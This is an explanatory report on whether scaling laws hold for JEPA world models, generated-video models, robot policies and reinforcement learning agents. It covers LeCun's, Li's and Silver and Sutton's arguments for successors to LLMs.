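SIGReg penalises embeddings that don't form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. It projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the points along each line follow a bell curve. Collapsed embeddings would all land on the same point, so they would incur a large penalty. The weight λ is the only setting in the loss that needs careful tuning.

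### Comparing JEPAs of different sizes

LLMs that share a tokenizer are all trained to predict the same next token, so their losses are comparable. A JEPA predicts embeddings that it helps to create. If one encoder's embeddings were the same as another's but with every number halved, its loss would be lower even though its predictions were no better. Developers can correct for this by standardising the embeddings, but an encoder can also lower its loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, including things a robot needs to know. A larger encoder that captured more detail could therefore have a higher loss than a smaller one and still be more useful.

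Researchers therefore usually test what they can do with the embeddings. They freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise objects or movements from the embeddings. They also use world models for planning, where a program searches for a series of actions whose predicted result is close to the embedding of a goal image. Maes and colleagues also measure surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. LeWorldModel's measured surprise rose sharply when objects teleported, but not significantly when they changed colour.

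Another solution is to give models of every size the same frozen encoder and scale only the predictor. The models then all predict the same target, so researchers can fit a scaling law to their losses. But the law describes only the predictor, and a successor might need a better encoder as well.

### Gains from larger video encoders

Early JEPAs improved with scale. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) found gains from more images and larger models. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, suggested that its video data was less varied than the image collections used to train competing models.

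V-JEPA 2 followed with more than a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues scaled up one thing at a time and measured average accuracy on six classification tasks:

| Change | From | To | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of videos | 2 million | 22 million | 1.0 |
| Encoder size | 300 million parameters | 1 billion | 1.5 |
| Training steps | 90,000 | 252,000 | 0.8 |
| Resolution and clip length | 256 pixels, 16 frames | 384 pixels, 64 frames | 0.7 |

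Together these changes raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%, removing about a quarter of the errors. Every change helped, but a single increase in each factor isn't enough to show whether the gains follow a power law. In a separate comparison, improving data quality by filtering a large collection of YouTube videos raised accuracy by 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in the number of videos did.

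After this training, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The combined system could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data, although it needed images of intermediate goals. So training on a lot of ordinary video can reduce how much robot data a system needs, which matters because robot data is expensive.

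*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for the video stage. It replaces V-JEPA 2's target encoder and predictor with SIGReg and gives the encoder only 5% of each clip. Compared with V-JEPA 2 on the same data, LeVJEPA used 20.8 times less compute at the smallest size tested, 7.6 times less at the middle size and 5.6 times less at the largest. The saving shrank with size, so it could disappear at larger scales. But LeVJEPA was also 1.9 points more accurate at the largest size, so the saving at equal accuracy may have shrunk less.

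With the same compute as its rivals, LeVJEPA scored 61.0% on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in still pictures, while the best rival scored 53.4%. On a test of recognising movements, it scored lower, at 40.4% against 43.6%. This weakness matters because the system is meant to learn how the world changes, though longer training reduced it. The middle-sized model used only about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, and Kuhn and colleagues leave testing at the scale of the largest video models to future work.

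LeWorldModel is smaller still, and its developers haven't fitted a scaling law for it. It trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large pretrained encoder. It beat that rival on two of four simple control tasks, but was worse on the easiest one. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt the model from scratch and trained it on Super Mario Bros. It predicted the next five steps well and could move Mario to nearby goals, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle. A loss measured over a few steps would not have revealed this failure in planning.

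### Scaling laws for generated video

Models that generate video are easier to compare, because they are all trained to reproduce the same footage. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce and colleagues fitted power laws to world models and to agents that imitate recorded players, mostly using video games. The tokenizer, task and architecture all strongly affected the coefficients, so a law measured in one setting may not hold in another.

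The most thorough recent study uses driving. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained more than 200 diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into video. The models had between 1.6 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The best loss for each compute budget followed this curve, with C in units of 10^12 FLOP:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 · C^(−0.154)

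At this slope, halving the reducible loss takes about 89 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same slope for text, 0.155, but this is probably a coincidence. The driving models' loss is a squared error, and the slope would be different if the errors were not squared.

Besnier and colleagues then predicted the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model before training it. They predicted 0.0753 and the result was 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. The error looks small because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had reached 0.0828 with slightly less training, so the larger model achieved a little over 60% of the predicted improvement. Besnier and colleagues think the shortfall probably arose because they had to lower the learning rate to keep the larger model stable. If so, better tuning might remove it.

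They also tested how much footage the models needed. For a model with 135 million parameters, they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated the remaining clips to keep the amount of training the same. The loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours, the loss was much higher. Repeated video can replace a lot of new video, at least for a small model, but larger models trained for longer would probably need more new video.

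Lower loss improved control only slightly. After further training to follow a given route, the 1.1-billion-parameter model strayed from it by an average of 3.92 metres and the 9-billion-parameter model by 3.84 metres, a difference of only 2%. The two models had different training schedules, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage. Planning requires a model that responds correctly to steering, and picture quality is a poor guide to that.

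Other studies also find that larger video models do better, but they don't fit curves to their results. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) reports that training loss on robot and human video kept falling as models grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. *YoCausal* (2026) ranked video generators on tests of cause and effect and found a correlation of 0.70 between performance and parameter count. But large and small models often differ in their training data too, and larger models don't always do better. On one of the tests, where people scored 79.1%, a 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video scored 56.5%, below the 58.9% of an earlier version with 2 billion parameters.

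### A scaling law for robot world models

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, avoided shifting targets by giving every model the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data contain 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot activity, because some robots had several cameras. The loss is the average error over nine predicted steps in scenes excluded from training.

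They fitted an ordinary power law and a second-order version, in which the slope changes with compute:

L(C) = E + A · C^(p − q ln C)

Both fits used models of up to 2 billion parameters. For real robot footage, the published values give these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary power law | Second-order law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.286 | 0.288 |
| 10^22 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10^23 | 0.219 | 0.223 |
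| 10^24 | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| Floor | 0.182 | 0.218 |

The two laws are nearly indistinguishable up to 10^22 FLOP, but they predict very different gains from further scaling. Increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP would lower the loss by about 0.011 under the ordinary law and by 0.004 under the second-order one. The second-order law was about three times as accurate at predicting the losses of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Zholus and colleagues chose it for that reason, however, so an independent test would require a still larger model.

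If the second-order law is right, only about 2% of the loss at 10^23 FLOP is reducible. Robot world models would then be close to saturation at a thousandth of the compute used to train a large LLM. Zholus and colleagues attribute this to training repeatedly on the same recordings and expect further progress to require more varied ones.

The floor can be lowered, though. The first models were trained to predict only two steps ahead using their own outputs. When Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, and added sharper images, the floor fell. The new method also became more efficient than the old one above about 10^21 FLOP, which makes it a real example of a crossover. Scaling also depended on the encoder. Predictors built on V-JEPA 2.1 scaled predictably, but those built on the older V-JEPA 2 did not, so a developer who had tried only V-JEPA 2 might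 have concluded that this approach doesn't scale.

Lower loss made the models better at planning, but only when their training matched the way the robot used them. In a task that required reaching around an obstacle, smaller models trained on two-step predictions often beat larger ones. After the ten-step training, performance rose steadily with compute. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in this order:

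| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a position | about 10^20 |
| Doing so while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion-parameter one at grasping (67% against 60%), lifting (50% against 30%), and picking up and placing an object (27% against 21%). Zholus and colleagues tested the version of each size that had received the most compute, so these results can't separate the effect of a larger network from that of more training. The larger model, which is the largest JEPA predictor they know of, still failed to pick up and place the object about three times out of four.

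### Hours, environments and model size

Most robot developers train a policy rather than plan with a world model. A policy is a network that maps what the robot sees directly to an action, and developers train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. The boldest claims about scaling policies come from companies. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced GEN-0, which it said it had trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, about 40 times as much robot activity as RoboJEPA used. According to the company, errors in predicting the next action fell as a power law as the data grew. It also said that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as they were given more data, while models with 7 billion or more kept improving. Outsiders can't check either claim without the data.

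Academic work suggests that hours are a crude measure of training data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested how well policies worked in new places and with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in the training data. Once each environment had enough demonstrations, adding more made little difference. Ten thousand hours in one kitchen would therefore probably teach a robot much less than the same hours spread over a thousand kitchens.

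This complicates GEN-0's result, because a company that records more hours usually records in more places too. GEN-0's gains could therefore come from more varied data rather than more hours. If so, progress would slow once new recordings began to resemble old ones, even if the hours kept growing.

Human video could provide variety more cheaply, especially footage from cameras that people wear while they work. *EgoScale* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, used more than 20,000 hours of it and found that loss fell steadily each time the amount of data multiplied. Models with lower loss also performed better on a real robot. Zholus and colleagues cite the company Dyna Robotics, which claims a scaling law covering a million hours of human and robot video. Dyna measures how well its model predicts actions, which isn't the same as finishing a task. The video company Runway is taking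 a similar approach with Praxis-1, a model that learns from video before developers adapt it to a particular robot. The reason, according to Germanidis in *Runway*, an essay his own company sponsored, is that robot data is scarce while video is almost unlimited.

Present evidence suggests that robots improve with more hours of data, more environments and larger models. Of these, variety of environments has the best independent support. Larger models help when there is enough varied data. This fits both the floor that RoboJEPA's results approach and Generalist's account of its small models. Nobody has published an experiment that varies all three factors independently at the scale the companies describe. Such an experiment would show developers whether to spend more on chips or on recording robots in more homes.

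### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build world models at the start-up AMI Labs. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports on a talk in which he explained the move and called LLMs a dead end. Some of his technical arguments are stronger than others.

LeCun often compares the data that children and LLMs receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM. But V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking hours, and it understands the physical world far less well than a child does. The amount of visual data therefore can't fully explain the difference. Children also act on the world and see what happens.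 *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly argues that watching more clips isn't enough to establish what causes what, and that world models also need data on the effects of interventions.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when an LLM writes one token after another. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. These assumptions look wrong for current systems, which often notice and correct their mistakes during long tasks. Errors also accumulate in world models, because they feed their predictions back in as inputs. Training RoboJEPA on its own predictions reduced this problem, and LLM developers do something comparable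 when they train models on complete attempts at a task.

His strongest argument is against predicting video frames in full. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Predicting the full frame also wastes effort on details that don't matter. A JEPA avoids both problems and lets a planner search quickly. Tran cites early benchmarks in which JEPAs matched generative models with 1.5 to 6 times less data, but adds that researchers are still exploring whether the advantage holds at scale. Savings like these would lower the coefficient in a scaling law. No published result shows that a JEPA has a steeper slope than a generative model on the same video.

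AMI has the money to look for one. Reuters reported in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion, and Tran lists manufacturers, carmakers and aerospace firms among its intended customers. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, an article from a machine-learning conference in July, reports the company's claim that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models. AMI itself has made little evidence public. The closest thing to a published result is LeVJEPA, a small academic experiment for which LeCun and two of his co-authors list AMI as an affiliation. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, names AMI as a leading example of the field's secrecy.

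### Fei-Fei Li's case for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for creating ImageNet, co-founded World Labs in 2024. She argues that language describes the world without containing its geometry or dynamics, and that AI needs "spatial intelligence" to design buildings, guide robots or simulate experiments. Unlike LeCun, she wants world models to generate what they predict. World Labs' first product, Marble, creates three-dimensional scenes from text, pictures or video.

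In a 2025 essay on world models, Li acknowledged that they still lack a training task as simple and general as predicting the next token. That task made LLMs easier to scale because developers could train on almost any text and measure progress with one loss. World-model developers are still choosing between pixels, embeddings, three-dimensional scenes and robot actions, each with its own loss and data. Large investments could produce several separate scaling curves, none of which leads to general ability.

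Many researchers are making the same move. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs. Such decisions show where experienced people expect progress, but they don't measure actual progress.

### Video inside LLMs

The obvious reply to LeCun and Li is that LLM developers already train on images and video. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that several of the leading companies are also building world models, and that Google DeepMind announced plans for very large ones at the start of 2025. If video supplies what text lacks, these companies could add it to systems that already work, using data centres they already own.

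The two approaches also combine easily. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the result set records for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. Many robot policies are hybrids as well. The model π0.5 follows written instructions and, in Zholus and colleagues' tests, succeeded at picking up and placing objects 53% of the time, about twice as often as RoboJEPA. It never succeeded at the simpler task of lifting one, perhaps because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. (The comparison is rough, because RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal instead of an instruction.)

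This reply weakens the claim that world models will replace LLMs, but it doesn't show that adding video is enough. Training on video gives a model more to predict, while LeCun wants a system that predicts the consequences of its own actions and searches through them before it acts. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by giving an LLM trained on video and an action-conditioned world model the same recordings and compute. They could then compare how often each completes unfamiliar physical tasks as both grow.

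## Scaling in reinforcement learning from an agent's own experience

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting, whereas most of the world models and robots in the previous section learned from recordings. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, and its policy chooses an action. The environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that measures success. Training then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the improved agent goes back to acting.

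Because the agent creates its own training data, it needs compute instead of human text. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents that ran their networks about 2,000 times to generate games for each calculation that adjusted the network, so they left the adjustments out of their compute totals. An LLM's training text stays the same whatever the model does, but an agent's data changes as the agent improves, because a weak agent sees only the situations that weak play leads to.

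### Board games

DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations, which usually produces a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the search's moves and the game's result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better examples for the next round of training.

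Researchers compare such agents using Elo ratings, as in chess. If one player's rating is d points higher, its expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead gives about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP. On every board, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the agent played perfectly.

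Making the problem harder by enlarging the board moved this line to the right without changing its slope, much as a worse coefficient would. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results from small boards predicted results on larger ones. According to the fitted line, perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If the sevenfold increase held for ten more sizes, a 19×19 board would take between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, less than a large LLM training run.

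Neumann and Gros found the same straight lines in Connect Four and Pentago, another game about placing pieces in a row. Ratings rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or by about 350 for each tenfold increase in network size if training was long enough. In both games the trend ended only when the agents approached perfect play. The network's error on positions with known answers did not reliably predict how well it played, so even in these simple games, researchers had to measure playing strength directly.

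### Games where larger networks got worse

The same two researchers later found that the trend reversed in some games. In Checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell (Neumann and Gros, 2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*). Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play doesn't explain the decline.

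They trace the problem to how these games end. Players remove pieces from the board, so many different games finish in the same few, nearly empty positions. These positions appear often in the training data but matter little, because a search can solve them without much help from the network. As training went on, the largest Oware networks got better at endings but partly forgot the openings they had learned earlier.

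Neumann and Gros suggest that openings are easier to forget because their correct values keep changing as the agent improves, while the result of an almost finished game is settled. In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill the board instead of emptying it, so the endings are much more varied. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for Checkers.

This partly supports Michaud and colleagues' theory that networks learn the most frequent skills first. AlphaZero agents predicted the most frequent positions best, even though these were the hardest to solve by search. But the theory assumes that a larger network keeps the skills a smaller one has learned, and these networks didn't. A larger agent that makes its own data can therefore lack skills that a smaller one has, which would be less likely for a larger LLM trained on fixed text.

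### Single-player games

Scores in single-player games don't always rise smoothly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, reaching 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring an agent's "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any network in the same family could reach its score. They tested StarPilot and two similar games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, intrinsic performance I followed this formula:

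I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the network's size, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other values come from the fit. The formula closely resembles the one for LLMs, with experience in place of text. It can't predict an unseen score, though, because it measures performance in units of compute.

Each attempt at CoinRun, one of the similar games, either succeeds or fails, so the ratio of failures to successes is a more useful measure. Halving that ratio took about 5.7 times the compute on the easy setting and 4.2 times on the hard one. Dota 2 agents ran for up to 83 billion interactions, and at the highest skill levels they improved less than the trend implied. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this family of networks was approaching the limit of its performance.

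In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. The team tested Starpilot and Craftax, a game of exploration, fighting and survival. They fitted their scaling law to runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP and tested it on runs of up to 10^19 FLOP.

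| Game | Elo gained per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | about 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | about 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 224 | 60% |

Jones noticed that Hex resembles a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute would win two-thirds of the time. In the other games, the win rate is closer to 60%, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

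At 10^19 FLOP, both of Zheng and colleagues' agents finished about 80 points below the prediction. The last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot, close to the fitted rate, but only about 123 in Craftax, a little over half the fitted rate. These runs used settings extrapolated from smaller runs, so better settings might close some of the gap. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, although it used 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion.

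Craftax's curve also dipped in the middle. At 10^14 FLOP the larger of two networks played better, at 3 × 10^14 the smaller one did, and at 10^15 the larger one was ahead again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they discovered the more rewarding dungeon. Replacing one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from seeing more data for the same compute. But fighting matters again beyond the first level, where the agent has to defeat enemies to open each door. Because the dip depends on how this game distributes its rewards, the team doubts that every environment has a scaling law.

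### Simulated robots

Experience is expensive outside a fast simulator, so it matters whether an agent can learn more from each step. Value-based methods are designed for this. They train a network to estimate how much future reward an action will bring, and they can reuse old experience many times. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied 12 simulated control tasks, varying how many times they updated the network for each new step of experience. The amount of data D needed to reach a given level of performance fell as this ratio, σ, rose:

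D = D_min + (b/σ)^a

D_min is the minimum data the agent needs, however often it reuses that data, and a and b are constants. A developer can therefore use more compute to make up for less experience at a predictable rate, but can't go below D_min. Reuse also makes the network overfit to old experience, and after too many updates the network can lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call plasticity loss. Rybkin and colleagues reduced both problems by lowering the batch size and learning rate as reuse increased. They used small networks of fixed size, so their law doesn't cover the effect of making the network larger.

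Value-based agents have often failed to improve with larger networks. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that adding parameters alone can make them worse, and that they perform better when the network predicts which range a value falls in instead of estimating a single number.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, had more success by changing what the agent learns. They gave it a goal, such as a place to reach in a maze, but no demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Given an action, one of its networks learned to tell which future situations came from the same attempt and which came from others. From this, the agent learned which actions tended to lead towards a goal.

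Agents of this kind usually have about 4 layers. Using up to 64 layers improved performance 2 to 5 times in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times in long mazes, and more than 50 times in some tasks with a simulated human body. The improvement came in jumps, so the researchers didn't fit a scaling law. An agent with 4 layers threw its body towards the target, one with 16 walked to it, and one with 256 learned to vault over a wall. In the hardest maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, when the researchers ran out of compute.

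A further experiment explains part of the gain. Wang and colleagues trained a deep network and a shallow one on the same experience, which a third agent had collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was also deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A larger network helped only with good data, which took a capable agent to gather. In preliminary tests on fixed datasets, extra depth gave little benefit. More conventional value-based methods didn't benefit from more than four layers, even when they collected their own data.

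These studies show that learning from experience can scale, sometimes with a very regular trend. But the largest run with a fitted law used one ten-millionth of the compute of an LLM trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each game or task. Slopes measured in Elo also can't be converted into slopes for LLMs. The results support the claim that more compute makes an agent better at a given game, but they don't show whether it would make one agent better at everything.

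### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think scaling would still work for agents that learn from their own experience. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI trained on human data is running out of good material to learn from and can't easily go beyond what people already know. They expect the next generation of agents to learn over long periods instead of in short conversations, and to act in the world through more than text. These agents would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and would get their rewards from measurable results instead of human opinion. Silver and Sutton think human judgement limits an agent because the agent can't learn to prefer an idea that its judges fail to appreciate.

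In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that LLMs imitate what people say without having a real goal or learning from what happens, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He sees this as another case of his "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods that use more compute usually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks the lesson will count against LLMs because they depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, though people often cite it in favour of LLMs.

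Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up based on this approach. Press reports in 2026 put its first funding round at around $1 billion. The company doesn't appear to have published a scaling law or any other result that would let outsiders test the idea, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from games.

The forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* gives a more technical argument for learning through interaction. A text predictor learns which things occur together, but an agent needs to know what its actions will cause, which can be quite different. For example, someone who reads that people are carrying umbrellas can infer that it is probably raining, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. The post suggests that developers have been scaling the wrong thing, and that training models to predict the results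 of their own actions would restart progress.

One reply to the post is that this is only one of many untested ideas, including synthetic data, so it is weak evidence about whether current methods have reached their limits. Another is that text contains powerful abstractions that people developed over centuries, while reinforcement learning needs far more data to learn anything. The second reply seems more serious, because a successor trained without text would have to rediscover much of what text provides, and unlimited data doesn't help if the agent learns very little from each piece.

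### Rewards outside games

AlphaZero could play as many practice games as its developers wanted because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won. Most work has no such rules. If an agent writes a business plan, its developers may have to wait years to find out whether the plan was good, and even then the result will also depend on many other things. They could ask people to rate the plan immediately, but the agent would then be relying on human judgement, which Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

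Silver and Sutton propose combining real measurements with feedback from the user. An agent that helps someone get fit might receive rewards based on heart rate, sleep and step count, and adjust the mixture if the user is unhappy with the results. This is reasonable for goals with several good measurements, but weaker where every measurement leaves out something important, because an agent that optimises harder will find more ways to raise the measurements without achieving the goal. Nobody has published a scaling law for an agent trained on rewards like these.

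Software and mathematics fall in between, because programs can test code and check answers, as they do when developers train LLMs with reinforcement learning.

### Experience at the speed of the world

The Craftax agent's 135 billion frames would take about 4,300 years to collect at one frame per second. A thousand robots working without a break could collect them in a little over four years. Many copies of an agent can share what they learn, but each copy still needs its own robot, laboratory or customer.

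Current agents also need far more experience than people do. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play Dota 2 as well as their projected best agent, which would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience. Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that a learner needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, the learner would have driven 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth as far. Both comparisons overstate the gap, because people already have years of experience of seeing and moving, and Waymo didn't need all those miles to learn to drive.

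Agents need more experience when rewards are delayed. In Hilton and colleagues' digit-labelling task, the number of interactions needed grew roughly in proportion to how far back the agent had to look to assign credit for a reward. Longer delays mostly changed the scaling law's coefficient, not its exponent. If the same is true of real work, a task with feedback ten times further away would need about ten times as much experience, and more compute would still help. However, the toy task was much easier than a long project, because each step was independent of the others and the agent didn't have to explore.

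Developers can reduce the need for real experience by reusing it more often, as Rybkin and colleagues did, or by training the agent in a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. The simulator's speed is limited by the available compute rather than by the pace of events in the real environment. But an agent that practises in an inaccurate simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and developers still have to collect enough real experience to build it.

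### Whether skills transfer

A general successor to large language models has to apply what it learns in one setting to problems in another. The scaling studies contain little evidence on this. Wang and colleagues trained agents on goals no more than 3 units away in a maze, then tested them on goals up to about 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, while those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest. Depth helped the agents combine short routes into a longer one, but this test took place in the same maze as the training.

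Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, once expected it to be the last missing piece of AGI and now doubts it. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with him, he saw scores rise in the laboratory without an equal gain in reliability outside it. Developers choose training tasks to teach certain abilities and then test models on similar tasks, so improvement on the tests is almost guaranteed. He also thinks learning from experience is broader than reinforcement learning. People practise kicking a ball by trial and error, but they often learn mathematics by reading and thinking, with no obvious reward. Tworek's company, Core Automation, is looking for a different method, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but his experience is still relevant because few people have seen reinforcement learning at a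 larger scale.

The most practical response to these problems is to start with an LLM. It already has broad knowledge, so it can attempt a task sensibly and receive some reward, whereas an untrained agent might never succeed by chance. Hilton and colleagues also expect pretraining to narrow the gap between agents and people. Sutton is sceptical because he thinks researchers who start from human knowledge tend to find it hard to move beyond it. AlphaGo Zero supports his view. It learned Go without human games and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But even random play finishes a game of Go and produces a winner, whereas random typing will never produce a sizeable working program. An agent that learns to write software from nothing would therefore need some other way to earn its first rewards.

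If developers do start with LLMs, learning from experience looks more like the next stage of LLM development than a replacement for it.

### Search and symbolic proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero method to mathematics. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A neural network suggests steps, a search program tries combinations of them, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that succeeded. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

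At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems that follow explicit rules, and he welcomed AlphaProof as support for this view. The result shows that such a combination can work very well, but not that the symbolic part is essential, because LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard a year later with proofs in ordinary language.

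More compute improves only some parts of a hybrid. A correct proof checker can check more proofs if it runs faster, but it can't become more correct. The network improves with more training, and the search improves when it can examine more possibilities. Jones measured how training and search trade off in Hex and found that ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search during play. With that extra training, an agent that had needed to examine 480 positions before each move could play equally well by examining about 32. For any one network, the benefit of more search eventually levelled off, so continued progress also required a better network.

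The symbolic part also provides a reliable reward that the agent can use millions of times without asking a person, so it is a source of training data as well as a safeguard against mistakes. Older symbolic systems had no learning part for compute to improve. Transformer recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. A faster computer would have applied those rules sooner but wouldn't have added any.

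Marcus's preferred design therefore depends on scaling more than his criticism of scaling might suggest. He may well be right, though, that compute produces better results when a network has something dependable to learn from. Extending the design beyond mathematics and software would require building checkers for other kinds of work. Even in mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

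## Whether past successors restarted stalled curves

Nobody can measure a successor to LLMs before it exists, so Alexander argues from history. In Astral Codex Ten he lists landmarks such as deep learning and the transformer, but he doesn't say which older method had stalled before each one. He also expects laboratories not to risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale.

### The technology S-curve

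Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised a similar idea in his 1986 book *Innovation*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort engineers had put into it, which produced an S-curve. Early effort achieves little, then progress is fast, and finally the curve flattens as the technology nears a physical limit. A rival that works on a different principle can then begin its own S-curve with a higher limit, so on this view long periods of growth are chains of S-curves.

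A chain of successors produces steady growth only if each one arrives on time and raises the limit by enough. Suppose each one raises the limit tenfold and a new one arrives every ten years. Performance then grows by an average of 26% a year. If one successor takes fifteen years to arrive, growth over that stretch drops to 17% a year. If it arrives on time but raises the limit only threefold, growth drops to 12%.

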